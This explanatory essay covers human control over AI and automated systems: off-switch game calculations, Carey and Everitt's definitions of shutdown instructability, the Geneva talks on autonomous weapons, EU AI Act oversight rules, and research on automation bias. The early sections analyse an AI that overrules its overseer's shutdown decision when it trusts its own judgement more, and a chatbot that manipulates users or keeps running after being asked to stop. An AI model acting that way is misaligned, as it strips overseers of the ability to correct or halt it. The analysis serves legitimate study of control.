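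The machine in the game wants whatever the person wants, but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an act whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and let her decide. Switching off is worth 0. A faultless person will allow the act if U is positive and switch the machine off if U is negative, so she gets U or 0, whichever is greater. On average, the three options are therefore worth:

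- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as great as both U and 0, so its average can't be lower than the value of acting or of switching off. Deferring is therefore never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the act being good and some to it being bad.

Suppose a machine is considering an act that gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 10 with probability 0.3. If it acts without deferring to anyone, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone without being programmed to obey.

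People make mistakes, however. Say the person gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the act is good or bad. She now allows a good act with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

value of deferring = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

At e = 0.1, deferring is worth 6 and still beats acting. At e = 0.3, deferring and acting are both worth 4. When e is higher than that, the machine does better by ignoring her.

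The 0.3 limit equals the chance that the act is bad, and this holds generally. If the act is good with probability p, and p is more than a half, deferring is better only while e is less than 1 − p. The machine therefore defers only to people who are wrong less often than it expects to be. A machine that is right 99 times in 100 would overrule a doctor who is wrong twice in 100. That might be good for the patient, but the doctor isn't in control of a machine that obeys her only while it rates her judgement above its own.

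A nurse who approves everything by reflex gives the machine no reason to defer either. She allows every good act and every bad one, so deferring to her is worth 7 − 3 = 4, the same as acting without her.

The machine may also be overconfident. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the act being good, when the true figure is 0.7, and the person errs at a rate of 0.1. It calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6. The machine has overruled her when she could have corrected its mistake. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) show that machines of this kind may ignore a person's instructions if the person isn't fully rational or if the machine starts with inaccurate beliefs.

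### A definition of being able to switch it off

Carey and Everitt define control over shutdown without assuming that the person is rational or that the machine's goals match hers. Their example is a very capable chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. The chatbot might manipulate a user so that she doesn't ask it to stop, or, if she does ask, it might open a new window and continue.

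They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements:

- It is obedient. If the user asks it to shut down, it does so with probability 1.
- It ensures that the user is vigilant. Given what she knows, she asks it to shut down whenever she should expect that to be better than letting it continue.
- It is cautious. On average, shutting it down leaves her no worse off than a neutral level, which they set at 0.

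They write obedience as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request to shut down and S = 0 is the shutdown. The "do" means that we suppose the user makes the request, whether or not she ever would. If someone has cut the wire behind the stop button on the ward and the nurse never presses it, none of her requests has failed. The button still doesn't meet the definition, because pressing it wouldn't cause a shutdown. This is the same point as Dennett's "whichever", in a form that a computer could check against a model.

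A vigilant user can still be overcautious. A nurse who switches the agent off every night is perfectly vigilant, but the hospital has wasted the money it spent on the agent. The more she knows about what the agent will do, the less often she needs to stop it.

The requirement of caution is needed because obedience and vigilance could both hold even when stopping the agent would do too much harm. An agent could obey every request and tell the nurse everything, but arrange the ward so that stopping it would leave thirty patients without pain relief. She would then be right not to press the button.

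Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable system benefits its user, in the sense that its expected value to her is at least 0. When letting the system continue would be worse than stopping it, a vigilant user asks it to stop and an obedient system does. When she lets it continue, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The system's expected value to her is therefore at least that of a shutdown, which is 0 or more on average if the system is cautious.

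The definition also distinguishes control from good behaviour. A chatbot could manipulate its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then do the opposite of what she asks. It would shut down exactly when it should. Carey and Everitt call such a system "shutdown aligned", and if it is also cautious, it has the same guarantee of benefiting her. But if she changes and now simply wants it to do what she says, it will still do the reverse. In their example, she would then be better off if it shut down, but it won't shut down when she asks.

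They use this kind of case to test whether a person is really in control. A system is "non-obstructive" if it still does at least as well as shutting down when the person's values change and her requests change with them. They prove that a system is non-obstructive under all such changes that don't undermine her vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. So a doctor's ability to get a different outcome by changing her mind can be defined exactly, at least for the decision to stop.

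In theory, this does very well on the three tests. Two mathematicians with the same model would reach the same verdict, many designs fail, and there is a proof that passing secures something worth having. Carey and Everitt also found that some earlier proposals for controllable systems fail. One compensates the machine for the reward it loses when someone shuts it down, so it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. But such a machine has no reason to maintain the off switch, and it might build other programs that don't stop when it does. An improved version has the machine plan for both being shut down and staying on, while disregarding its own influence on which happens. That gives it a reason to keep the switch working, but not to keep the person properly informed.

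### What the proof needs to know

Inspectors on a real ward would have to know what is good for the patients, because vigilance and caution both depend on it. Carey and Everitt admit that their definitions include the person's true utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is for her. Engineers who had that function could build a machine to maximise it and would have much less need to let anyone correct the machine. The definitions are exact, but two inspectors could apply them and disagree because one thinks a drowsy, comfortable patient is better off than an alert one in mild pain.

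Another difficulty is that the system has to ensure that a particular person is vigilant. The ward agent could be shutdown instructable with the day nurse, who checks the charts, but not with the night nurse, who has been awake for eighteen hours. Certifying the software alone would therefore mean very little.

Meeting the requirements also takes certainty, which no real system provides. Carey and Everitt explain that even an occasional lapse leaves possible situations in which the person suffers because she has failed to control the system. Engineers can accept less than certainty if they limit the damage a failure can do, and how reliable the system must be depends on how much damage is possible. Suppose vigilance or obedience fails on one night in 10,000, and a failure can kill at most one patient. The expected loss is then at most one ten-thousandth of a life each night. If a failure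 could kill 10,000 people, the same reliability would allow an expected loss of one life a night.

Even "shut down" needs a definition. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other programs might achieve nothing. Carey and Everitt think a system should ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly, but inspectors could disagree about what "responsibly" means.

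Their definition also covers only the instruction to shut down. They note that a shutdown instructable system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided the overall effect was good enough that a vigilant person wouldn't stop it. Most people would say its users had lost some control.

### Many meanings and several purposes

The philosopher Scott Robbins doubts that the phrase "meaningful human control" has a single meaning, since each word can be read in several ways. "Meaningful" might describe the control, or the human, who would have to be qualified for the job. It might even describe what people should keep control over, such as judgements about what makes a good life. The human might be the designer, the operator, the person affected or the government. They might control the data a system learned from, its inputs, its outputs, or whether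 anyone uses it for the task at all.

Four candidates for the human and four for the thing controlled give at least sixteen questions about the ward agent. A hospital that says the agent is under human control could be answering any one of them, so inspectors who have only that phrase will disagree. Each question may still have an exact answer. "Does the patient control her own dose?" and "Does the regulator control which drugs the agent may use?" are much easier to answer than "Is it under human control?"

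The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks people should first say why they want control. She distinguishes five purposes: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions. Each may require a person in a different place. If the purpose is safety, evidence about what works should determine where to put a person, or whether to have one. If it is responsibility, an organisation can choose the person somewhat arbitrarily, as long as everyone knows who is responsible. If it is dignity, a person probably has to make the final decision. In a later comment, *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), she argues that people can control AI-enabled weapons in various ways, and that policies to reduce the risks need a careful classification of these forms of control.

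### Exact standards and adequate ones

Robbins and Davidovic both give reasons to be more specific. A more thorough sceptic could say that being specific won't help, because any definition of control will either miss the point or be impossible to check. If a standard uses only things that inspectors can count, such as seconds, signatures and error rates, a system could pass and still fail to serve the standard's purpose. If it uses words such as "relevant reasons" or "good for the patient", it covers what matters, but inspectors will disagree about whether a system meets it.

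The driving score and the four properties show both halves of this problem. Carey and Everitt's definition is a particularly good example because it is exact but still depends on knowing what is good for people. But the argument wrongly assumes that inspectors will disagree whenever a criterion includes a moral term. Nobody needs a theory of well-being to see that the chatbot that reverses its user's instructions is manipulating her, or that a patient who has stopped breathing is worse off. Inspectors disagree mostly about cases in between, and a hospital can design its system to avoid those cases or choose someone to decide them.

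People can meet any countable standard without achieving its purpose, as when a driver is under the alcohol limit but too exhausted to drive safely. How often this happens matters, and for some purposes people can find out. If hospitals that meet a standard give as many harmful doses as those that don't, the standard is a bad one. Countries can learn in the same way whether their alcohol limits prevent crashes.

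One reply to the sceptic is therefore to give each purpose a standard of its own. For Davidovic's five purposes, the hospital might use checks like these:

| Purpose | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | The rate of harmful doses with and without the nurse's approval | A rare disaster that hasn't happened yet |
| Responsibility and accountability | Whether a named manager set the agent's limits and had its test results | Whether she understood them |
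| Morality and dignity | Whether a doctor talked to a dying patient before any decision that might shorten his life | Whether the doctor listened |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Whether patients could learn what the agent does and refuse it | Whether they felt free to refuse |
| Stability of institutions | Whether patients and their families trust the ward | Whether it deserves their trust |

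The safety standard is the easiest to improve, because inspectors can compare it with what happens to patients. They have no similar record of how much dignity the patients kept. A rule that a doctor must talk to a dying patient is still worth having, because listening to someone is part of respecting them, but a busy doctor could satisfy it in thirty seconds while looking at his phone. Most of the checks can be gamed like this. If the hospital requires the nurse to record a reason for every approval, someone will build a menu of reasons, and nurses will often just pick the first one.

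A standard can also vary with the situation. Calvert describes a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini for if-then rules about weapons. The "if" part covers the mission, its location and how the weapon works, and the "then" part covers what a person has to do. A hospital could write similar rules. The agent may make a change alone if it is under half a millilitre an hour and the patient's breathing is normal. If the patient is dying, a doctor must decide. Two inspectors could check whether the agent followed these rules. They might disagree about whether half a millilitre was the right limit, but that is a medical question, and hospitals already have ways to settle those.

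Separate standards will sometimes conflict, as brake tests and emissions tests on a car rarely do. Every approval that makes someone clearly responsible for a dose also delays the patient's pain relief. However control is defined, someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable. A safety standard might even favour leaving the nurse out. Calvert discusses Mary Cummings's argument that, because people make mistakes when they work with automation, machines that do a task better than people should be certified to do it. But he also cites a warning that nobody has yet worked out how to certify that a machine is better than people at safety-critical tasks.

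A standard can pass all three tests without being good, as Davidovic's last purpose shows. She allows that people sometimes want only the appearance of control, because it helps them trust an institution. A standard for that would be easy to write. It could require a large red stop button beside every bed. Inspectors would agree about whether the buttons were there, wards without them would fail, and the families would feel better, even if the buttons weren't connected to anything.

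## What treaties and laws ask for when they require human control

Lawmakers who require human control have rarely specified what it involves, partly because the governments that must accept a rule want different things from it. Their longest attempt to do so concerns weapons that choose their own targets, and diplomats have spent more than a decade negotiating a few words.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

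The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. It wanted people to keep such control over each attack. The word "meaningful" excluded token control, and governments could support the phrase before agreeing on the details.

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A missile can meet this requirement even if nobody can control it after launch, because an officer who thinks carefully before launching it has exercised judgment.

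"Appropriate" also allows a low level of human judgment. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, US delegates stress that the word deliberately sets no single threshold, because how much judgment is sufficient varies by system, mission and even function within one weapon. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They are right that a commander needs to think less about a torpedo decoy than about a missile aimed at a city street. But an inspector can't apply a variable standard unless somebody states how it varies.

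Most of the negotiation took place in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The group began by noting that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*). In 2023 it added that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*).

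Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that a November 2024 draft would have prohibited using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". That prohibition was gone by 18 December 2025. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with international law, and that states "should" ensure it.

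The new phrase combines the campaigners' noun with something close to the American adjective. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking in 2025 whether the phrase meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If so, people would have to control only the conditions in which a machine carries out attacks, whereas Article 36 wanted them to control each attack. The phrase also ties control to a single purpose, obeying the law. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks that respect requires a person to consider each killing.

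### The five measures in the December draft

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. People can still have control over such a weapon in the sense of controlling its effects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) delegate told the expert group in 2026 that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. (The remarks come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript and not an official record.) The draft lists five measures for controlling those effects, and some are much easier to inspect than others.

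The draft provides that states should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics. An inspector could check that a named officer authorised each mission and recorded an assessment, but the draft sets no minimum for how much time or information the officer needs. Sari (2026), a professor of international law, argues that nobody can finish verifying a target when the weapon is activated, because the operator and the machine share the task. For example, an officer who switches on a ship's radar-guided gun can decide that anything approaching very fast from the north is a missile, but the gun has to establish whether a particular object fits that description. The officer's assessment covers a category of objects, and somebody still has to decide how reliably the machine must recognise objects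 in that category.

The draft also says that those responsible should be able to "adequately" anticipate and control the weapon's effects. This is circular by itself, since the measures are supposed to explain what adequate control is. But the draft adds limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and an inspector can check all of these against a weapon's log. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle in 2% of its engagements. With a limit of four engagements, the expected number of wrong attacks per mission is at most 0.08, and with a limit of 500 it is at most 10. Limits on time and area can't replace a limit on engagements, because a swarm could make 500 attacks in one valley in ten minutes. So the ICRC had good reason to object when a later proposal left out the number of engagements. Its delegate also pointed out that the measures contain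 no figures. A state could claim to have set limits even if it allowed a weapon to operate for a month over an area the size of Belgium.

The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, even by learning as it operates. An inspector could compare the parameters at launch with those at the end, but this would miss some changes in what the weapon targets. For example, if one parameter is "tanks" and the weapon learns during the mission to count tractors as tanks, its targets change while the parameter stays the same. This is the sort of behaviour that led Matthias to worry about learning machines. "Significantly" is also vague, and "material", the word the chair chose for the revised draft in September 2026, is unlikely to end many arguments. The United Nations transcript shows that he chose it because he found words such as "substantially" ambiguous.

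An off switch is easier to test. An inspector can send the signal and time the response, once someone has defined "timely" in seconds. Under the draft, however, states should ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. A drone that blows itself up after three hours would therefore pass, even if nobody could recall it sooner. The mechanism limits the harm the drone can do, but it doesn't let anyone call off the attack after launch.

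The remaining measure would confine a weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The perimeter is easy to inspect, but it may be too large to limit the weapon much. The restriction on targets, which was gone from the text by July, was probably the strongest measure in the draft. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships, with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be back in ordinary service when the weapon strikes it, while a tank remains a military objective. Since a soldier isn't an object, the restriction would also seem to have ruled out weapons that target people.

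### The last week in Geneva

In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft whose paragraph 36 kept most of the remaining provisions. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the paragraph's main parts as a responsible chain of command, limits on operations, a guarantee that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC wanted a stronger text but urged states to adopt at least this one.

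When the group met on 31 August for its final week, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" can be read as describing only the judgment. The United Nations transcript shows that delegates understood this. Israel's delegate welcomed the change because people could easily read the old phrase as meaning ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that armed forces need. The Greek delegate preferred the old wording but accepted the new, since the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had asked states to apply "human" to both judgment and control.

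The British point is sound as engineering, since software that keeps a drone inside a boundary does control it. But a weapon can have many such controls and still leave no one able to change the result, so a delegate who wanted to keep people in charge was right to care about the word order.

Delegates also disagreed about whether users must be able to act on their judgment throughout an operation. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human could hardly intervene meaningfully. This is a strong objection to requiring constant control over every weapon, but a much weaker one to requiring it over a drone that circles for six hours looking for a tank. A rule could treat air defence systems and such drones differently.

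The ICRC's delegate insisted that all the measures were required, even if their details varied, and that states must not present them as options. Canada's delegate did not think states were obliged to take all of them together. If Canada is right, a state might limit the area of operation without providing an off switch.

On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph under which states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring lethal autonomous weapons systems that nobody could use lawfully. The December draft had included an earlier version of it. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Switzerland warned that weakening the text further would put all of it at risk.

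The next evening the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets talks run past a deadline, and the group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, officially still the 4th. The text requires control and human judgment to ensure that states comply with the law, and lists measures for exercising them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version narrows the applicable law from all international law to the laws of war. It also drops references to ethical considerations, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In Reuters's *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a campaigner said that states had diluted three years of work in the last hours.

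Narrowing the law matters because soldiers may usually shoot an enemy without first trying to arrest him. Human rights law, as the ICRC's paper explains, permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had affirmed that human rights law applies to these weapons as well. Control that satisfies the laws of war could therefore fall well short of what a police force would need. (The chair's own summary refers to the international law applicable in armed conflict, which a state could read a little more widely than Human Rights Watch does.)

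The loss of explicit requirements for predictability and explainability affects the commander directly. The tracing condition requires someone who is in a position to understand the weapon, and this condition is harder to meet if the weapon's makers had no duty to make it understandable. The adopted text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement implies some predictability, but a manufacturer would probably find it easier to satisfy than an explicit one.

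### What the states think they agreed to

Hours before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate explained how her country interpreted it, according to a United Nations transcript. She said the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the paragraph on mission parameters doesn't prevent a weapon from acting on its own within parameters a human has already authorised, including to navigate or protect itself.

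The drafting history casts some doubt on Turkey's claim that the text creates no new standards. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the December draft had moved human judgement and control from the section on existing law to the section on obligations specific to LAWS. But the ICRC's delegate also said that control over effects follows from existing law, so Turkey and the ICRC can agree that nothing is new while disagreeing about what existing law requires.

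A week later, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide the specific forms and methods of that control. Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control, and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another machine transcript, records both speeches.

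Suppose officers send a drone over a valley for an hour to attack tanks, and nobody can recall it. Russia could say that its officers had chosen this form of control. Turkey could say that its officers had authorised the parameters and needn't do more. Austria might well say that nobody was in control for that hour. Inspectors from the three countries would then disagree about whether the drone was under human control, although their governments had accepted the same text. The text still sets some limits. An army that released a drone to attack anything that looked military, wherever it flew, would struggle to defend itself on any of these readings, because nobody could anticipate the effects.

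The requirement applies only to weapons that fit the group's description of LAWS, which also needed interpreting. The chair explained that whether a system fits depends on what it can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. A weapon that chooses among objects in a category, such as tanks, fits the description, but one that attacks a particular formation picked out by officers apparently may not. An army might therefore avoid the requirement by naming a formation, even a large one.

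### Two more years

By September, 76 states wanted to negotiate binding rules, Human Rights Watch reports. Seventy of them were members of the convention, a majority of its 128 members but not a consensus. Before the Review Conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The conference's president said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

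Under the mandate, the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told Anews and other reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

The mandate from the previous Review Conference, in 2021, also used the word "elaborate". States agreed to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures, and Human Rights Watch called the mandate vague at the time. The new mandate is somewhat better, because states now have a shared text and have agreed to produce an instrument, and because the number that want binding law has risen from 40 to 76. But those states still cannot outvote the others. Their alternative is to leave the convention's process, as the states that banned landmines and cluster munitions did. That would produce a stronger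 rule, but probably without the countries that build most of the weapons.

### Article 14

During the last week in Geneva, a side event compared the European Union's AI Act with a South Korean law to see how governments could put "human judgment and control" into practice. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the event under a title that refers to the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The AI Act doesn't apply to systems for exclusively military use, but it is already binding law, and the EU could adopt it without Russia's consent.

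Article 14 of the Act concerns high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare payment. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
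- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The Geneva measures mostly limit what the machine may do, while Article 14 describes what the person overseeing it must be able to do. This is partly because an official reviewing a welfare decision usually has time to reverse it, while a gunner facing a missile doesn't. Article 14 also improves on the Geneva wording by requiring a halt to be safe, not just timely. If stopping the ward agent left thirty patients without pain relief, the stop button wouldn't meet that standard, however quickly it worked.

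An inspector can test whether an overseer is able to override or stop a system, and can test the overseer's understanding by planting errors and seeing whether they are found. However, the phrase "appropriate and proportionate" again appears instead of a number, and Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That helps, because an override button is of little use if managers punish overseers for pressing it.

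The most exact rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work, where a false match could be especially damaging. Inspectors can check that two people verified a match more easily than they can tell whether the second person looked at the picture or at the first person's answer.

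None of this applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The ward agent is medical software, so it would probably belong to the second group. Until then, a hospital can install it without meeting Article 14. Afterwards, the nurse would have to be able to override any of its doses, and would have to stay aware that she might be trusting it too much.

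## What happens when people supervise automated systems

A law can require the nurse to stay aware that she might trust the ward agent too much, but it can't give her the ability to do so. How well people supervise machines is an empirical question that researchers were studying long before AI agents existed.

### Why watching is the hard part

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles in the 1970s, divided a supervisor's job into five functions. As Baum and colleagues describe them, the supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it while it works, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the results. On the ward, the doctor plans each patient's pain relief and a technician enters the limits. The nurse watches the screen overnight and steps in if a dose looks wrong. In the morning the staff go over what happened and adjust the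 limits.

People are bad at monitoring, and they get worse the longer they do it. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. Anyone can see a pointer jump, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the decline.

A reliable machine makes monitoring harder. Suppose the ward agent makes 180 changes an hour, or 1,800 in a ten-hour night, and one change in 9,000 is harmful. The nurse will meet a harmful one every five nights on average. If the firm makes the agent ten times safer, she will meet one every fifty nights, and few nurses would still be looking by then. Her patients are better off, but her monitoring contributes less to their safety. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out a related problem in 1983. Automation takes over the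 routine work and leaves people to handle the emergencies with less practice.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
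|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looked down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looked down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown and planned to steer round her | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow the car | Watched the road |
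| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms, and they relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. But the alarm gave the operator a fifth of a second, too little for anyone to react. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations that Volvo simulated.

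A television show was streaming on Vasquez's phone, and the board concluded that the phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor as the probable cause. The board also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier and whose managers rarely checked the recordings of operators at work.

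In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The next year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

People in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had only limited control over what happened.

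Vasquez fits this description only partly, because she could have put the phone away. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Elish also discusses, is a clearer example. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed, and early accounts put much of the blame on them.

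Blaming an operator can therefore be unfair in two ways. She may have had no real chance to prevent the harm, or she may have had one and still carry blame that others should share. The Tempe crash is an example of the second. Uber's designers built a system that was safe only if someone paid attention for hours to a car that nearly always drove itself, and no court has convicted any of them.

### Wrong advice

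People also make mistakes when they are paying attention, because automation bias leads them to trust the machine too much. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that worked perfectly. Some students also had an automated aid that told them about events on the instruments. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Mosier and Skitka found similar errors among professional pilots.

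A language model's errors can also mislead the doctors who use it. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice was always correct.

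Experience helps, but only partly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Neither this experiment nor the one in Pakistan had a group that worked without advice, so some of the errors may have happened because the cases were hard. The flying task with students gives better evidence that the aid itself caused errors.

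Making people do more than click can make them worse at catching errors. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's work on images. Those who had to correct any error they reported were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because finding an error meant extra work. People who were already sceptical of AI caught more errors, which gives the hospital a reason to assign sceptical staff to supervise its system.

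Ben Green (2022) compared this sort of evidence with 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He concluded that the policies assume abilities people mostly lack, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and correcting its mistakes. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because an agency can justify a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who oversees it. He proposed requiring the agency to show first that the algorithm is suitable and that people can oversee it as planned, and then to let the public review the case.

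Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but Green would rightly expect the hospital to show that they catch mistakes. The hospital could test this by planting errors in the agent's recommendations during a trial and counting how many its nurses notice at four in the morning. If they notice only one in five, the hospital shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

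### The case for doing what the machine says

If people are so bad at correcting machines, perhaps they should stop trying. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects complete deference but first sets out the argument for it. The argument is that if a system is reliably better than you at answering some kind of question, you will be right most often if you adopt its answer and set your own reasons aside, because any compromise gives weight to the less reliable source.

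The arithmetic is on the side of deference. Say the ward agent judges correctly 95 times in 100 whether a patient's breathing is about to slow, the nurse judges correctly 85 times in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree 18.5% of the time:

0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.185

When the nurse and the agent disagree, the agent is right in about 77% of cases (0.1425 ÷ 0.185). If the nurse always overrules it, the ward's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. She can improve on 95% only by identifying disagreements in which she is more likely than not to be right, and overruling the agent in those.

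People don't seem to be good at picking out the cases where they should overrule an automated system. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI systems did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were better by themselves, but adding people tended to make things worse when the AI system was better.

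Lange has three objections to complete deference. The user may know something that the system doesn't, and a system's good record can lead her to assume it has already taken everything into account. Human experts hesitate and contradict themselves, which warns their listeners, while many AI systems give no such warning. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict has nothing to fall back on. He proposes that people defer by default to a system with a proven record, but withhold or reconsider their deference on any of four grounds:

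- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

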